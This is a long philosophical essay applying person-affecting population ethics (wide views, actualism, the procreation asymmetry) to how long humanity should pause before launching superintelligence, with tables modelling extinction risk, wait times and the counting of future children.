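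Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, starts from harm minimisation, the principle that we should choose the option whose people fall least short, in total, of the best lives they could have had. This alone does not help with cases like Clare's, because each possible child lives in only one outcome and so has no better life to fall short of. Meacham adds a rule for deciding who counts as the same person. We match everyone who is already alive with herself, then pair as many of the remaining people as possible, one to one. If several pairings meet these conditions, we use the one that makes the harm smallest. Clare's two possible children become counterparts, so the child who dies at 40 falls 40 years short.

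The people paired as counterparts don't need to have anything in common. A girl born in Lagos under one AI policy could be the counterpart of a boy born in Lima under another. Such a pairing is hard to justify as a claim about identity, but it gives the verdict most people want.

Ralf Bader has defended a stricter approach, on which we can compare two outcomes only if they contain the same number of people, because only then can we pair everyone in one outcome with somebody in the other and see which set of lives is better. When the numbers differ, some people have no partner, and on his view neither outcome is better than the other.

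Parfit's own solution, which does not pair people across outcomes, is that coming into existence with a good life is good for the person who gets that life, even though never existing is not bad for anyone. Similarly, killing someone harms her if the rest of her life would have been good, even though a dead person is not badly off. He concludes that something can benefit a person without making her better off than she would otherwise have been. His Wide Principle holds that one outcome is in one way worse than another if the people in it benefit less than the people in the other outcome would have.

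An outcome can benefit people less in total or benefit each person less, and Parfit thinks that both matter. If the total is the same, it is better for fewer people to have better lives, so N people at a well-being of 100 is a better outcome than 2N people at 50. But 2N people at 100 is better than N people at 100, so his principle is not neutral about numbers. He also thinks it would be wrong to increase or ignore risks to humanity's survival. He calls the principle person-affecting, but it counts the good lives of possible people in favour of creating them, as impersonal views do.

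### The same child, counted two ways

If humanity survives, some child will fill a given place among next year's births. In this example, a launch now carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, and the risk falls by 10% a year, to 17.4% after a ten-year pause. The child would live 1,400 years on average after a successful launch. During the pause, the child has an ordinary child's prospects, modeled as a death rate of 1/73 a year to match Bostrom's figure for life expectancy at birth. With the pause, the child can therefore expect to live about 1,020 years.

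The value of an immediate launch for the child depends on how to treat the case where the launch fails and no child is born. If that case is left out, launching now gives whoever fills the place 1,400 years, and the pause gives them 380 fewer expected years. If an empty place counts as zero years of life, the 50% chance of one lowers the value of launching now to 700 years, and the pause is better by 320 years.

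The two calculations use the same facts and differ only in whether we average over every way the launch could go or only over those in which the child exists.

### If a child who never lives loses nothing

On the first reading, a launch today does not endanger anyone born afterwards, because the danger has passed by then. Children born during a pause would still face the launch. The table gives the expected number of these children whom the launch would kill, excluding those who would die earlier of other causes.

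| Pause | Children born before launch | Risk at launch | Expected number killed at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 year | 130 million | 45% | 59 million |
| 2 years | 260 million | 40.5% | 105 million |
| 10 years | 1.3 billion | 17.4% | 227 million |
| 20 years | 2.6 billion | 6.1% | 158 million |

We can add these children to the timing model for people alive today to see how much they affect the best launch date. For each child born before the launch, we subtract the number of years we expect the child's life to fall short of 1,400. Children born after a successful launch have no shortfall, and neither do children who are never born. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait drops from 9.4 years to 8.5, and the risk at launch rises from 18.6% to 20.4%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait drops from eight months to zero.

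The effect is modest because people alive now outnumber the children and gain far more from a safer launch. On this reading, counting the children always weakens the case for starting a pause, but it can strengthen the case for extending a long one. One more year of waiting exposes another 130 million children to the launch, but it makes the launch safer for all the children already born. In the table, the number of expected deaths peaks after about nine and a half years. With the more realistic death rates used earlier, 1% a year for people alive now and 0.2% for children, the best wait for people alive now is about 17 years, and including the children lengthens it to about 18.

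This is an odd way to care about children, because they have good lives, and even those who die at the launch may have had happy childhoods, yet they add only losses to the calculation. Simply counting deaths would be odder still. If the only choice were between extinction today and extinction in a century, and the population were growing, a planner who counted deaths would prefer extinction today because fewer people would be there to die. Meacham's measure avoids this result. The people born during that century would not have fared better under the other option, while people alive today would lose the rest of their lives if extinction came at once.

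### If the coming places are sure to be filled

On the second reading, we treat the coming generation as a fixed number of places, and extinction takes a whole life from each place. Suppose that we count the next 20 years of births. At 1.6% a year, this adds 0.32 people for every person alive now, or about 2.6 billion. If launch comes after t years, at risk P, a child born after the launch has an expected life of

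(1 − P) × 1,400

and a child born s years before the launch has an expected life of

73 × (1 − e^(−s/73)) + e^(−s/73) × (1 − P) × 1,400

The first part of the second formula covers the years before the launch. The rest is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the expected years after it. Adding these sums to the total for people alive today lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.2 and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to 15.4%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.8 years.

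The best wait gets longer because children can't die before they are born, so they lose nothing from delay. After 9.4 years, the extra safety from waiting no longer makes up for the deaths among people alive today. But another year of waiting would cut the risk by nearly two percentage points, which would give each child still to come about 26 more expected years. With the more realistic death rates, counting the same 20 years of births lengthens the best wait from about 17 years to nearly 20.

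Counting children born during a pause hardly affects the choice between launching now and never launching. Without a launch, the average person alive now has 40 years left and each newborn has 73, while a successful launch would give all of them 1,400. Counting the children lowers the highest risk at which launching beats never launching only from 97.1% to 96.6%.

The result depends much more on how many years of births we count.

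| Births treated as certain | Number of children | Best wait from 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| Next 20 years | 2.6 billion | 11.2 years | 15.4% |
| Next 50 years | 6.5 billion | 14.2 years | 11.2% |
| Next 100 years | 13 billion | 18 years | 7.5% |
| Next 1,000 years | 130 billion | 38 years | 0.9% |

A wide view gives no reason to stop counting at 20 years. If the children of 2040 have places that extinction would empty, so do the children of 2140. The further ahead we count, the closer we come to an impersonal view, on which the loss of future generations is the main reason to avoid extinction. The difficulty of predicting births doesn't justify a cutoff either, because a planner who is unsure how many places there are should use an estimate rather than zero.

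A successful launch might also change the number of births. People who expect to live for centuries may delay having children or have fewer, in which case a pause would lead to more births than a successful launch. A wide view that matches people one to one would leave the surplus children without counterparts. By keeping the 1.6% constant, the calculation therefore leaves out part of the problem about numbers, which can arise even when nobody dies.

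### Can we count on children who are not yet conceived?

People often plan for future children as though those children were certain to exist. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* (tlevin, 2022) gives several examples. An education official spends a year writing a better kindergarten curriculum, which reaches classrooms six years later. The five-year-olds it helps had not been conceived when she wrote it. An architect works on sea walls for Bangladesh that take 20 years to build and then save thousands of people from a typhoon, many of them under 20. A hiker leaves broken glass on a path, and ten years later a child cuts herself on it. He is relieved to hear that she is eight, because on a presentist view his carelessness did not matter if she did not yet exist.

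The examples are convincing against presentism, but as tlevin acknowledges, they do not show that creating more people is good. They also support the second reading less than they seem to. The girl on the path exists whether or not the hiker picks up the glass, and the teenagers in Bangladesh are alive when the typhoon arrives. They are like children born during a pause, who will be alive when the launch comes. But an immediate launch that fails harms nobody who would have been born later, because it prevents them from being born.

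In the comments on tlevin's post, Noah Scales says we should count future people if others are going to have children anyway, but not if their existence is our own choice. A company deciding whether to launch can say that billions of parents will have children whatever it does. This is true as long as the launch goes well. If it fails, it will prevent those parents from having children, so the children's existence did depend on the company's choice. Ordinary family decisions make it certain that there will be children, but the planner is deciding about the launch, which could prevent them.

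Another commenter asked Scales whether a planner who builds a sea wall should also count the children whom the rescued people will later have. Scales answered that the planner should count the lives saved but not those children. Applied to preventing extinction, the same rule would exclude everyone born afterwards.

### Which reading the published theories support

Meacham's theory supports the first reading, since under it a person who never lives suffers no harm. But he assumes that every option has a known outcome, so his theory has to be extended before it can apply to a risky launch. One extension compares lives only in cases where the child exists, which gives the 8.5-year wait above.

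Another extension matches people separately for each way the launch could turn out. Children born during a pause then have longer-lived counterparts only if an immediate launch would have gone well. In that case delay is worse for them; otherwise their good lives count neither for nor against the pause. When the alternative is an immediate launch at a 50% risk, the best wait under this version is about nine years. Both extensions shorten the best wait by less than a year.

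The theories of Hare and Frick also support the first reading. If everyone dies in 2027, "the children of 2030" describes nobody, so it is hard to see for whom the failed launch would be worse. Frick's requirement covers choices about which person to create, not whether to create anyone.

A strict same-number view supports neither reading, because it cannot compare survival with extinction, in which fewer people would ever live. Taken literally, it does not even imply that a failed launch is worse than a successful one. Its defenders would have to add a principle covering the eight billion people whom a failed launch would kill, perhaps by comparing outcomes only for those people. They would then be back to the presentist calculation for as long as extinction is possible.

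Parfit's principle supports the second reading and extends it to everyone who might ever live. He measures how good each outcome would be for the people in it, so a planner can multiply each benefit by its probability, counting a 50% chance of a 1,400-year life as 700 years. Parfit accepts the first reading's premise that never existing is bad for nobody, but he still thinks extinction is worse, because the alternative would have been so good for the people who would have lived.

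Even so, Parfit leaves some room for haste. In one of his cases, Jack is 70 and about to die. We can either give him one more year or ensure that a person who will live to 80 is born instead of a different person who would live to 60. Parfit thinks the second outcome is better, but finds it plausible that we ought to save Jack anyway, just as we may save our own child instead of several strangers. A government could likewise judge that a longer pause would have a better outcome, yet launch sooner for the sake of people dying now. But Parfit warns that if each generation gives its own members priority in this way, the quality of life could fall a little each time, and together they might "wreck the Earth".

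So Parfit's theory, which is not neutral about numbers, supports the second reading, but the neutral theories do not. Anyone who wants to remain neutral and still treat extinction as a loss to the children who would never be born has to explain why their places in the population are certain to be filled when the launch itself could leave them empty. On the neutral theories, newborns are a weak reason to hurry, and nearly all of the case for waiting comes from the interests of people alive today.

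### Two choices instead of one

Wide views also have trouble with choices made one after another, as Thornley shows with a case he calls Two-Shot Non-Identity. We first decide whether to create Amy, with a well-being of 1, and once that decision is final, whether to create Bobby, with a well-being of 100. Every person-affecting view permits either option in each choice taken alone. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, the result is the same as if we had chosen Amy over Bobby in a single decision, which wide views forbid.

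A permissive wide view allows the sequence. Thornley objects that this makes right and wrong depend on trivial details. He imagines two levers, the left of which creates Amy and the right of which prevents Bobby's existence. The permissive view allows us to pull both levers one after the other, but forbids pulling both if somebody ties them together so that we must pull both or neither. The view also gives up much of what made wide views attractive. A parent who could have a badly off child now and a better-off child later can usually have both, so the view would allow her to have the first and not the second.

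A restrictive wide view forbids the sequence. It implies that a woman who had a child like Amy decades ago must now have a child like Bobby if she can. It also implies that if she once declined to have a child, she may not now have one whose life would be less good, even if that life would be wonderful. Before advising a friend on whether to start a family, we would have to ask about every child she had or could have had. Person-affecting views were attractive partly because they leave such decisions to parents.

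Several defences attempt a middle way. On one of them, the sequence is wrong only if, when we created Amy, we foresaw the second choice or already intended to decline Bobby. This excuses the woman who could not have known what she would be able to do decades later. Thornley replies that the verdict is still strange if she did foresee the second choice, and he doubts that intentions ever determine whether an act is permissible, as opposed to whether the person who does it is to blame.

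Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley that tying the levers together matters because it removes two options, creating both people and creating neither. When those options are available, perhaps creating only Amy is permissible. Thornley answers with a case in which we can press one of four buttons, which create only Amy, only Bobby, both or neither. Risberg's suggestion would allow us to create only Amy when we could have created only Bobby, which a wide view is supposed to rule out.

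A defender can do better by judging whole plans in advance. On this version, any plan that ends with only Amy is wrong as long as a plan that ends with only Bobby is available. Once we have created Amy, the second plan is no longer available, and we may decline to create Bobby. Our mistake was not committing ourselves earlier. This resembles resolute choice, the idea that we should adopt a good long-term plan and stick to it even when a later step no longer looks required by itself. This version gives the same verdict on the buttons and the tied levers, but if the levers are separate and we failed to commit ourselves, it still allows us to pull the second lever.

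Thornley asks whose interests the commitment would protect. Amy's life is the same whether or not Bobby follows her. If we must create Bobby for his own sake, we would have to create him even if Amy had never lived, so the view would no longer be neutral about creating happy people. Resolute choice may be sensible when a person must stick to a plan to get something she wants. But here the earlier choice makes no difference to anyone the later one affects, so I find the restrictive view harder to accept than the permissive one.

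Parfit's principle avoids the problem because it makes Bobby's wonderful life a reason to create him in either case. The choice between the permissive and restrictive versions arises only for wide views that are neutral about numbers.

### A pause renewed every year

A pause that comes up for review each year works like the separate levers, and a law that fixes its whole course in advance works like the tied ones. Suppose the clinics with two stocks of a million frozen embryos could use the first stock in the first year of a pause and the second in the second year, when conditions have improved. Children from the first stock would have lives barely worth living, and children from the second would have wonderful lives. If parliament must settle both years in one vote and can afford only one stock, a wide view requires it to choose the second. If parliament votes each year and could afford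 both, a permissive wide view allows it to use the first stock and then leave the second in the freezer. The same children would then be born, with the same quality of life, as if parliament had made the forbidden choice in a single vote.

Most births during a pause do not come from a government programme, but they raise the same problem. On average, a child born early in a ten-year pause can expect about 1,020 years, while a child born after a successful launch can expect 1,400. If the launch failed, the world would have had the first group of children but never the second. On a permissive view, this adds nothing to the case against a risky launch, because the later children are optional at every review. This is the first reading, and it gives a best wait of about 8.5 years.

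On a restrictive view, the children already born create a duty towards later ones. Since wide views match people one to one, one way to apply this is to treat one place after the launch as certain for each child born during the pause. A ten-year pause would then make ten years of later places certain, so the calculation would cover about 20 years of births, as in the second reading. The best wait would be about 11.5 years. The longer the pause has lasted, the more future children the government would have to count, even though nothing about those children has changed.

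The government that decides on the launch would probably not be the one that started the pause. On a restrictive view, a new government would then have to accept less risk if its predecessors had paused for ten years rather than two, even if the danger and the number of people alive were the same in both cases. A permissive view avoids this, but it makes what the government may do depend on the form of the law. Officials who wanted to launch early could replace a fixed ten-year plan with yearly votes, and it would become optional to consider children they would otherwise have had to consider.

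## Actualism: when the choice settles whose interests count

On wide views, it is unclear whether anyone loses anything when a failed launch prevents children from being born and nobody is born in their place. Actualism counts only people who ever live, so on this view nobody loses anything by never being born. But a decision about AI helps determine who will ever live, so an actualist cannot list the people whose interests count until after the decision.

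### No merely possible people

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that we should respect the interests of people not yet born, but only of those who will actually live. Gustafsson (2024) explains in *The Need for Merely Possible People* that Quine held this view for a reason outside ethics. He did not want to accept that there are possible people who never become actual, and we can hardly respect the interests of people if there are no such people. Gustafsson rejects the restriction but lists Mary Anne Warren, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, Elizabeth Harman, Josh Parsons and Daniel Cohen as defenders of much the same idea.

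Actualism also has an everyday appeal. Bax's *What is Moral Actualism* describes Kalani, who chooses to leave for New York and so never has a baby she might have had. She has no duty to consider that baby's interests, because nothing she does will affect them. If she has the baby instead, the child's interests count fully, even in judging what Kalani did before the birth. Actualism therefore avoids the presentist's mistake about the girl who cuts herself on the hiker's broken glass. It also counts the people born long after a decision about AI, whereas a necessitarian has to leave out nearly all of them.

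In *Voices From Another World* (2007), Hare separated two versions of actualism. Under strong actualism, we judge every option by how it affects the people who in fact exist. Under weak actualism, we judge each option by how it affects the people who would exist if we took it. The two versions always give the same verdict on the option we take, because the people who exist under that option are the people who in fact exist. They can give different verdicts on the options we turn down.

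### Launch, survival and extinction

Suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a 15% risk of killing everyone and that a ten-year pause would cut the risk to 5.2%. In the basic timing model, each person alive now can expect 1,190 more years from an immediate launch and 1,042 from the pause. Launching now is better for them because 15% is already below the 18.6% at which that model has them stop waiting. (With more realistic death rates the limit is about 8%, and the example would need a lower risk.)

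An actualist also needs to know what happens next, because the outcome determines who else counts. The table uses the outcome to determine who counts, but it uses the odds at the time to evaluate each option, so a launch is not wrong merely because it turned out badly. Never existing is treated as zero years of life. For simplicity, the table also assumes that the same people would be born in every case where a launch goes well, and likewise for a pause.

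| What happens | Who counts besides people alive now | Was the choice right? | If existing cannot be better than never existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, then extinction | nobody | yes | yes |
| Launch, then survival | everyone born after the launch | yes | yes |
| Ten-year pause | everyone born during or after the pause | yes | no |

In the top row, the launch killed everyone, so the eight billion people alive at the time are the only ones whose interests count. The launch was still right, because it gave each of them 148 more expected years than the pause would have. Trillions of people might have lived if the launch had gone well or never happened, but they never exist, so they have no complaint. If the only alternative had been a permanent ban, the launch would have been right at any risk up to the 97.1% found earlier. In this row, the launch is right whenever the odds favoured the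 living, even if they never agreed to it.

If humanity survives the launch, the people born afterwards count too. They have good lives and would never have been born under the pause, so they have even more reason to approve of the launch than people already alive at the time.

With the pause, the eight billion people now alive lose 148 expected years each, or about 1.2 trillion in total. But the 1.3 billion children born during it can expect about 1,240 years each, or 1.6 trillion in total. So the pause is right if we choose it, even without counting anyone born after it ends. At a risk of 15%, then, whichever option we choose will have been right, because our choice determines who will exist, and so whose interests count.

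At higher risks, actualism does not excuse every launch. Suppose the risk today is 50% and a ten-year pause would cut it to 17.4%. Each living person then expects 700 years from launching and 909 from pausing. If a launch kills everyone, it was wrong, because only the living count and they would have done better to wait. If the same launch succeeds, it was right if at least about 2.4 billion people are born afterwards, or 18 years of births, because their interests then outweigh the harm to the living.

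Under actualism, choosing extinction can make that choice right, even when there is no risk. In a case from Jonathan Glover, a pill gives everyone alive the best possible life but makes them all infertile. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, gives living people a well-being of 10 if they all take it. If many of them don't, living people have a well-being of 8 and a great many future people have 10. For an actualist, taking the pill is right if everybody takes it, because only the people who take it count. If many refuse, future people count too, and refusing is right.

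The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that taking the pill makes things worse, and that the reason must have to do with the people who never get to live. Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter for their own sake, and so rejects actualism. But she argues that he has not ruled out the view that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. On this view, people who are never born matter, but their losing the chance to live does not count against the pill, or against a launch that ends in extinction. So someone who rejects actualism can still reach its verdict in the top row of the table.

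### Where existing has to be better than never existing

The eight billion people in the top row exist whether we launch or pause, so we can ask which option gives them more years. In the other two rows, we also have to infer that because people born afterwards have good lives, the choice was better for them than the alternative, in which they would never have lived. This assumes that existing can be better for someone than never existing, which many defenders of person-affecting views deny.

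Without the premise, we still count the people born after the choice, but we can no longer say that it benefited them. The launch that humanity survives is still right, but only because it was better for people already alive. The pause becomes wrong, because people already alive lose 148 years each and it is not better for anybody. These verdicts match a presentist's, and only the launch is still self-justifying. In her seminar notes *Person-affecting theories, part I*, Greaves raises a more basic worry for actualism. She considers a choice between a blissful future for one set of people and a hellish future for a different set. An actualist who rejects the premise cannot say that the blissful future is better for its inhabitants.

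The usual objection to the premise is that never existing cannot be worse for anybody. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* (2021), replies that a comparison can hold in a world where a person exists without holding in a world where she doesn't. A miserable person can prefer never to have been born, although she would have had no preferences if she had never been born. In the same way, given the interests she actually has, a world can be better or worse for her than one where she never exists. This reply suits actualists, because existing then benefits a person only in outcomes where she exists and her interests count.

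Greaves's notes also mention a guardian angel who looks after the interests of one possible person. Your merely possible sister's angel would surely want her to be born if her life would be wonderful. That makes the premise easier to believe but actualism harder, since the angel cares about a sister who never exists.

In a footnote to *The Parent Trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) also suggest a way to do without the premise, by replacing "better for actual people" with "has a greater sum of actual people's well-being". A world where you live happily clearly contains more of your well-being than a world without you, whether or not it is better for you. This restores the verdict on the pause, but it gives up the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. For many people, that idea was the reason to hold a person-affecting view.

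### The option we turn down

Strong actualists hold that if developers launch at a 15% risk, pausing would have been wrong, and that if developers pause, launching would have been wrong. John Broome, whom Spencer quotes, finds it "quite implausible that what one ought to do depends on what one does". Weak actualists avoid this by judging each option by the people who would exist if it were chosen, so both are permissible whichever developers choose. Campbell and Kaczmarek think Hare's labels mislead, because the actual world has no special role in the weak version.

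Weak actualism is stable, but it can imply that every option is wrong. We can adapt an example from Greaves to two ways of launching.

| | People alive now | A later group of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious launch | 10 | never born |
| Hasty launch | 11 | −100 |

If we launch cautiously, only people alive now exist, and they would have done slightly better after a hasty launch, so strong actualists conclude that caution was wrong. If we launch hastily, the miserable group exists too, and haste was plainly wrong. On this view, whichever launch we choose is wrong and the other would have been right. Weak actualists judge each launch by the people who would exist if we chose it, so they call both wrong. Yet the cautious launch is obviously the better choice.

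Hare objects that, under strong actualism, someone in this position knows beforehand that she will do what she ought not to do. She has a permissible option, but it would stop being permissible if she took it. Spencer calls such permissions elusive and argues that they can't exist. He reasons that whatever makes an act permissible must still be true if you perform the act, or you could never use the permission. He draws a parallel with belief. Your record of honesty may be good evidence that you would make a good politician, but it doesn't entitle you to believe that you would if the belief itself is strong evidence that you wouldn't. In the example, the case for haste depends on the miserable people not existing, but haste would bring them into existence.

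Spencer's replacement, stable actualism, gives priority to options that are best both for the people who in fact exist and for the people who would exist if we took them. Neither launch in the example is best for both groups, so the basic theory gives no verdict. Spencer offers two ways to complete it. Under the first, both launches are wrong. Under the second, we should choose the option that falls least short of the best available for the people who would exist if we took it. Caution falls short by 1 and haste by 99, so we should be cautious. Spencer is not sure that any completion is plausible.

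The repair does not rule out the gamble on extinction. Spencer rejects permissions that disappear when someone acts on them, but he accepts permissions that exist only when someone acts on them, such as the permission to launch at 15% risk. Under stable actualism, we are obliged to launch if we launch and obliged to pause if we pause, so we cannot break the obligation whichever we choose.

Spencer supports this kind of verdict by appealing to how we should feel afterwards. If we create a person whose life is happy, but less happy than that of someone we could have created instead, he thinks we should be glad we did and should not wish we had created the other. This is plausible about a child you know, but much less plausible as a test of a policy. Although extinction would leave nobody to be glad or sorry, after almost any launch that humanity survives there will be people who are glad to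 be alive. Their gladness would justify a careless launch as readily as a careful one, if the careless launch left them with lives worth living.

In *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret* (2021), Richard Yetter Chappell explains our concern for existing people as a modest partiality that we may show to those whose existence does not depend on the choice. He thinks we also have reason to create good lives. This partiality puts the living first but still counts the people who would have followed them, so an AI launch that caused extinction could not be justified on the ground that those people never came to exist.

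### Choosing twice

The gamble at least favoured the people who took it, but Gustafsson's new objection is that when choices come one after another, actualists can end up harming the only people they count. The example below uses his numbers but replaces his character Alice with the people alive now, and Bob with an equally large group of children born during a pause.

| Course of action | People alive now | Children born during the pause |
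|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 3 | never born |
| Pause, then favour the children | 2 | 5 |
| Pause, then favour people alive now | 4 | 1 |

At the end of a pause, the children exist and count. Favouring them gives a total well-being of 7, while favouring the older group gives 5, so an actualist who adds up well-being would favour the children. People deciding today can foresee that a pause would therefore leave them with 2, while a launch would give them 3. Since they will launch, the children will never exist, and the launch is the right choice for everyone who counts. But pausing and then favouring the older group would have given them 4, so by following the theory at each point they ended up worse off than if they had done the opposite both times.

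An actualist might reply that pausing would have brought the children into existence, and that their interests would then have counted against favouring the older group. Gustafsson answers that the children do not exist, because the launch went ahead, so on the actualist's own view their interests cannot justify the harm to people who do. He then gives a second case where this reply is unavailable. If you choose at once, Alice gets a well-being of 2. If you wait, you can either give Alice 1 and create Bob with 7, or give Alice 3 and create nobody. By the same reasoning, actualists who add up or average well-being choose at once, and Alice is left alone with 2 when she could have been alone with 3. Alice is the only person in either of those outcomes, so nobody else's interests could explain the loss.

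The result depends on people predicting their own later choices. If we ignore those predictions and aim for the best plan we could follow, we should pause in the first case, intending to favour the living. But when the pause ends, the children exist and the theory requires us to favour them. The living end up with 2, whereas an immediate launch would have given them 3. Gustafsson constructs a longer case in which this approach also leads to a result that is worse for everyone who exists in either outcome, and in which no available course satisfies the theory at every step. The living could try to bind the later decision with a treaty, but as with the presentist treaty of 2026, the theory would recommend breaking it once the children are alive.

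### A careless option in the background

Merely having a bad option available can also cause problems for actualism. Campbell and Kaczmarek imagine Wilma, who would pass on a genetic disease to any child she had. Her options match those of a society deciding about AI if we replace Wilma with the living and her child with an equally large group of later people.

| | People alive now | Later group |
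|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 10 | never born |
| Careless launch | 12 | −1 |
| Careful launch | 2 | 10 |

Actualism rules out the ban, which looks acceptable to anyone who thinks we need not create happy people. If we choose the ban, only the living count, and they would have done better with a careless launch. The careless launch is also wrong, because the later group would then exist and count, and a careful launch has the higher total. Only the careful launch passes, and it leaves the living much worse off than the ban. The living have to make this sacrifice and create the later group because they had the option of treating that group badly, even though that option is itself forbidden.

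This result holds for strong and weak actualism and for both of Spencer's completed theories. Campbell and Kaczmarek test two new versions of actualism that permit the ban, and find that each lets Wilma create a person with a hellish life for a slight benefit to herself. Harm-minimisation views permit the ban without this consequence. They permit it because it leaves the living only 2 short of their best option, while the careful launch leaves them 10 short and the careless launch leaves the later group 11 short.

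### Advice to someone still deciding

Suppose an official must choose between the launch at 15% risk and the ten-year pause, and asks an actualist which is right. The philosopher Krister Bykvist, quoted by Spencer, points out that on this view she would first have to know which one she is going to choose. If she already knows, she has no reason to keep deliberating.

Greaves's notes suggest that an actualist could answer that the theory says what makes acts right and is not meant as a method for choosing. This is a reasonable reply for many theories, just as an investor seeking the highest return may do better by following simple rules than by calculating returns. But those theories at least give a basis for judging which methods tend to lead to right acts. Here any method leads to a right act, so the reply doesn't help the official choose.

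Spencer thinks that deliberation can still do enough. It lets the official rule out every option that would be wrong if she took it, and then she simply has to choose, like Buridan's ass between two bales of hay. The theory favours neither option, so the comparison fits in that respect, but the ass loses nothing whichever bale it picks, whereas the official's choice may decide whether humanity survives.

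She also can't safely go by how likely she is to choose each option. The more confident she became that she would launch, the stronger the case for launching would look, so an industry that called the launch inevitable would be helping to justify it. When an option would create miserable people, confidence in choosing it counts against it instead. Cohen (2019), in *An Actualist Explanation of the Procreation Asymmetry*, describes how deciding against that option makes it seem permissible again, which raises the chance of taking it and so makes it seem wrong. In a paper with Brian Hedden, Hare argues against theories on which what you ought to do depends on what you believe you will do.

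Cohen keeps strong actualism as the account of what is permissible and adds a rule for people who do not yet know what they will do. Acts can be more or less wrong, depending on how far they fall short of the best alternative for the people who actually exist. Before choosing, we should work out how far short each option would fall if we chose it, and pick the one with the smallest expected shortfall. This handles the two launches well, since it picks caution, which falls short by 1, over haste, which falls short by 99. Campbell and Kaczmarek object that the cautious official still knows that her act will be wrong and that the other act would have been right.

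A note in Cohen's paper extends the rule to options with uncertain results by weighting each possible outcome by its probability given the choice. This changes how we judge extinction in the 15% launch. The earlier table was based on whether the living faced good odds, but under Cohen's rule we look at how they fare in each outcome, and they fare terribly in the 15% of cases where the launch kills them.

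The rule's recommendation depends on how we add up the shortfalls. Suppose any launch that would fail after ten more years of research would also have failed today. An immediate launch then falls short only if it fails, mostly because in about two-thirds of those cases a pause would have given the living some 1,100 years each. Weighted by probability, this shortfall is about 110 years per living person. The pause falls short if an immediate launch would have gone well, because people die while waiting. If we measure the harm to each person and add up the harms, the pause's expected shortfall is about 260 years per living person. Children born during the pause do not reduce it, because a good life for one person does not cancel a loss to another. The official should therefore launch, as presentism also recommends.

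If we instead compare totals for everyone who exists, the children's lives do make up for those losses after about 1.8 billion births, or 14 years' worth. The pause then has no expected shortfall, so the official should wait. She should also wait if the risk today is only 1%, because any chance of extinction leaves eight billion people with a complaint and no later births to outweigh it. A permanent ban would also be safe from criticism if humanity kept having children at the present rate for about another 1,150 years.

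Cohen says that his rule gives the same verdicts as a harm-minimisation principle that Michael McDermott defended in 1982, and Campbell and Kaczmarek describe that principle as measuring each person's harm separately. This suggests that the official should launch. If so, Cohen's rule can guide people who are still deciding, but its advice on the pace of AI is nearly the same as a presentist's, and the future people whom actualism was meant to count make almost no difference to it.

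Both ways of adding up favour a ten-year pause over an immediate launch if the risk today is above about 30% and the pause would again cut it by about two-thirds. Below that level, an actualist has to decide whether good lives for children born during the pause can make up for the deaths of people waiting for it to end.

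## Future miserable lives and the procreation asymmetry

Suppose a fast launch of superintelligence would give each person alive today one extra day of life, but a billion people born after 2100 would spend their whole lives in agony. After a slower launch, a billion different people would live instead, and they would be happy. An actualist who launches fast has to count the people in agony. Presentists and strict necessitarians don't count them, so they favour the fast launch because of the extra day.

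The usual fix is to add the procreation asymmetry. A miserable person then counts against any option that creates her, even if she would not otherwise exist, but a happy person who would not otherwise exist still does not count in favour of creating her. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, writes that most people, or at least most secular people in the West, accept both claims.

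The asymmetry needs explaining, because if the agony a person would feel is a reason not to create her, the joy she would feel seems an equally good reason to create her.

### Why only misery would count

The most common explanation of the asymmetry appeals to complaints. Pummer imagines a button that makes a person appear without making anyone else worse off. Eve would have 60 years of happiness, and Zeke would have 60 years of suffering. If you create Zeke, he has a complaint against you, but if you don't create Eve, nobody exists to complain.

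But Eve would have been grateful, so this explanation assumes that complaints can make an act wrong while the loss of gratitude someone would have felt cannot. Pummer admits that this is also an asymmetry, but thinks many people find it a compelling view of wrongness. Someone who doubts the original asymmetry can reasonably doubt this one too.

Johann Frick explains the asymmetry using conditional reasons. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but being able to keep a promise gives you no reason to make one. Likewise, Frick thinks our reason is to ensure that if a person exists, her life goes well. Creating Zeke fails this standard, while creating Eve and creating nobody both meet it. *Against Conditional Beneficence* disputes his principle that a reason that depends on a person's existence cannot also be a reason to bring her into existence.

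Frick also objects to treating people as interchangeable. The essay replies that someone can regard each person's good as irreplaceable without making reasons conditional on her existence. That seems right, so Frick's argument depends on the analogy with promises. The analogy works if a good life matters only because it meets a standard that applies to people who exist. A reader who thinks a good life is also worth having for the person who lives it will see a difference between Eve's life and a kept promise.

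Cohen's actualist explanation of the asymmetry is that Zeke, if we create him, is an actual person whom we have made badly off, while an Eve we never create is not actual. This explanation shares actualism's problem that our choice determines whose interests count.

### Suffering inside good lives

In its usual form, the asymmetry covers only lives that are bad overall, so it does not apply to the people in the earlier example whose lives are barely worth living after a rushed launch. Pummer's version covers some of them because he counts the suffering in any life, including a good one.

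He distinguishes two kinds of reason. A requiring reason can make it wrong not to do something. A permitting reason can make an act acceptable despite reasons against it, but can never make it a duty. Suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, and happiness gives us a permitting reason to create it. An act is wrong if the requiring reasons favour some alternative and the permitting reasons for the act over that alternative are too weak.

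Suppose Amy would have 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering. If the only alternative is to create nobody, we may create her, because the 60 happy years justify the 6 months of suffering. But suppose we could create Bobby instead, with 60 years of happiness and no suffering. Amy would have no more happiness than Bobby, so nothing justifies her extra suffering, and creating her instead of him is wrong. We can reach this conclusion without claiming that Amy would be better off never existing.

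Suppose different people would be born after a rushed launch than after a careful one, and those born after the rushed launch would suffer more without being happier. Pummer's view then gives us a reason for caution that ordinary narrow views do not. He leaves open how to weigh that reason against the deaths of living people during a pause.

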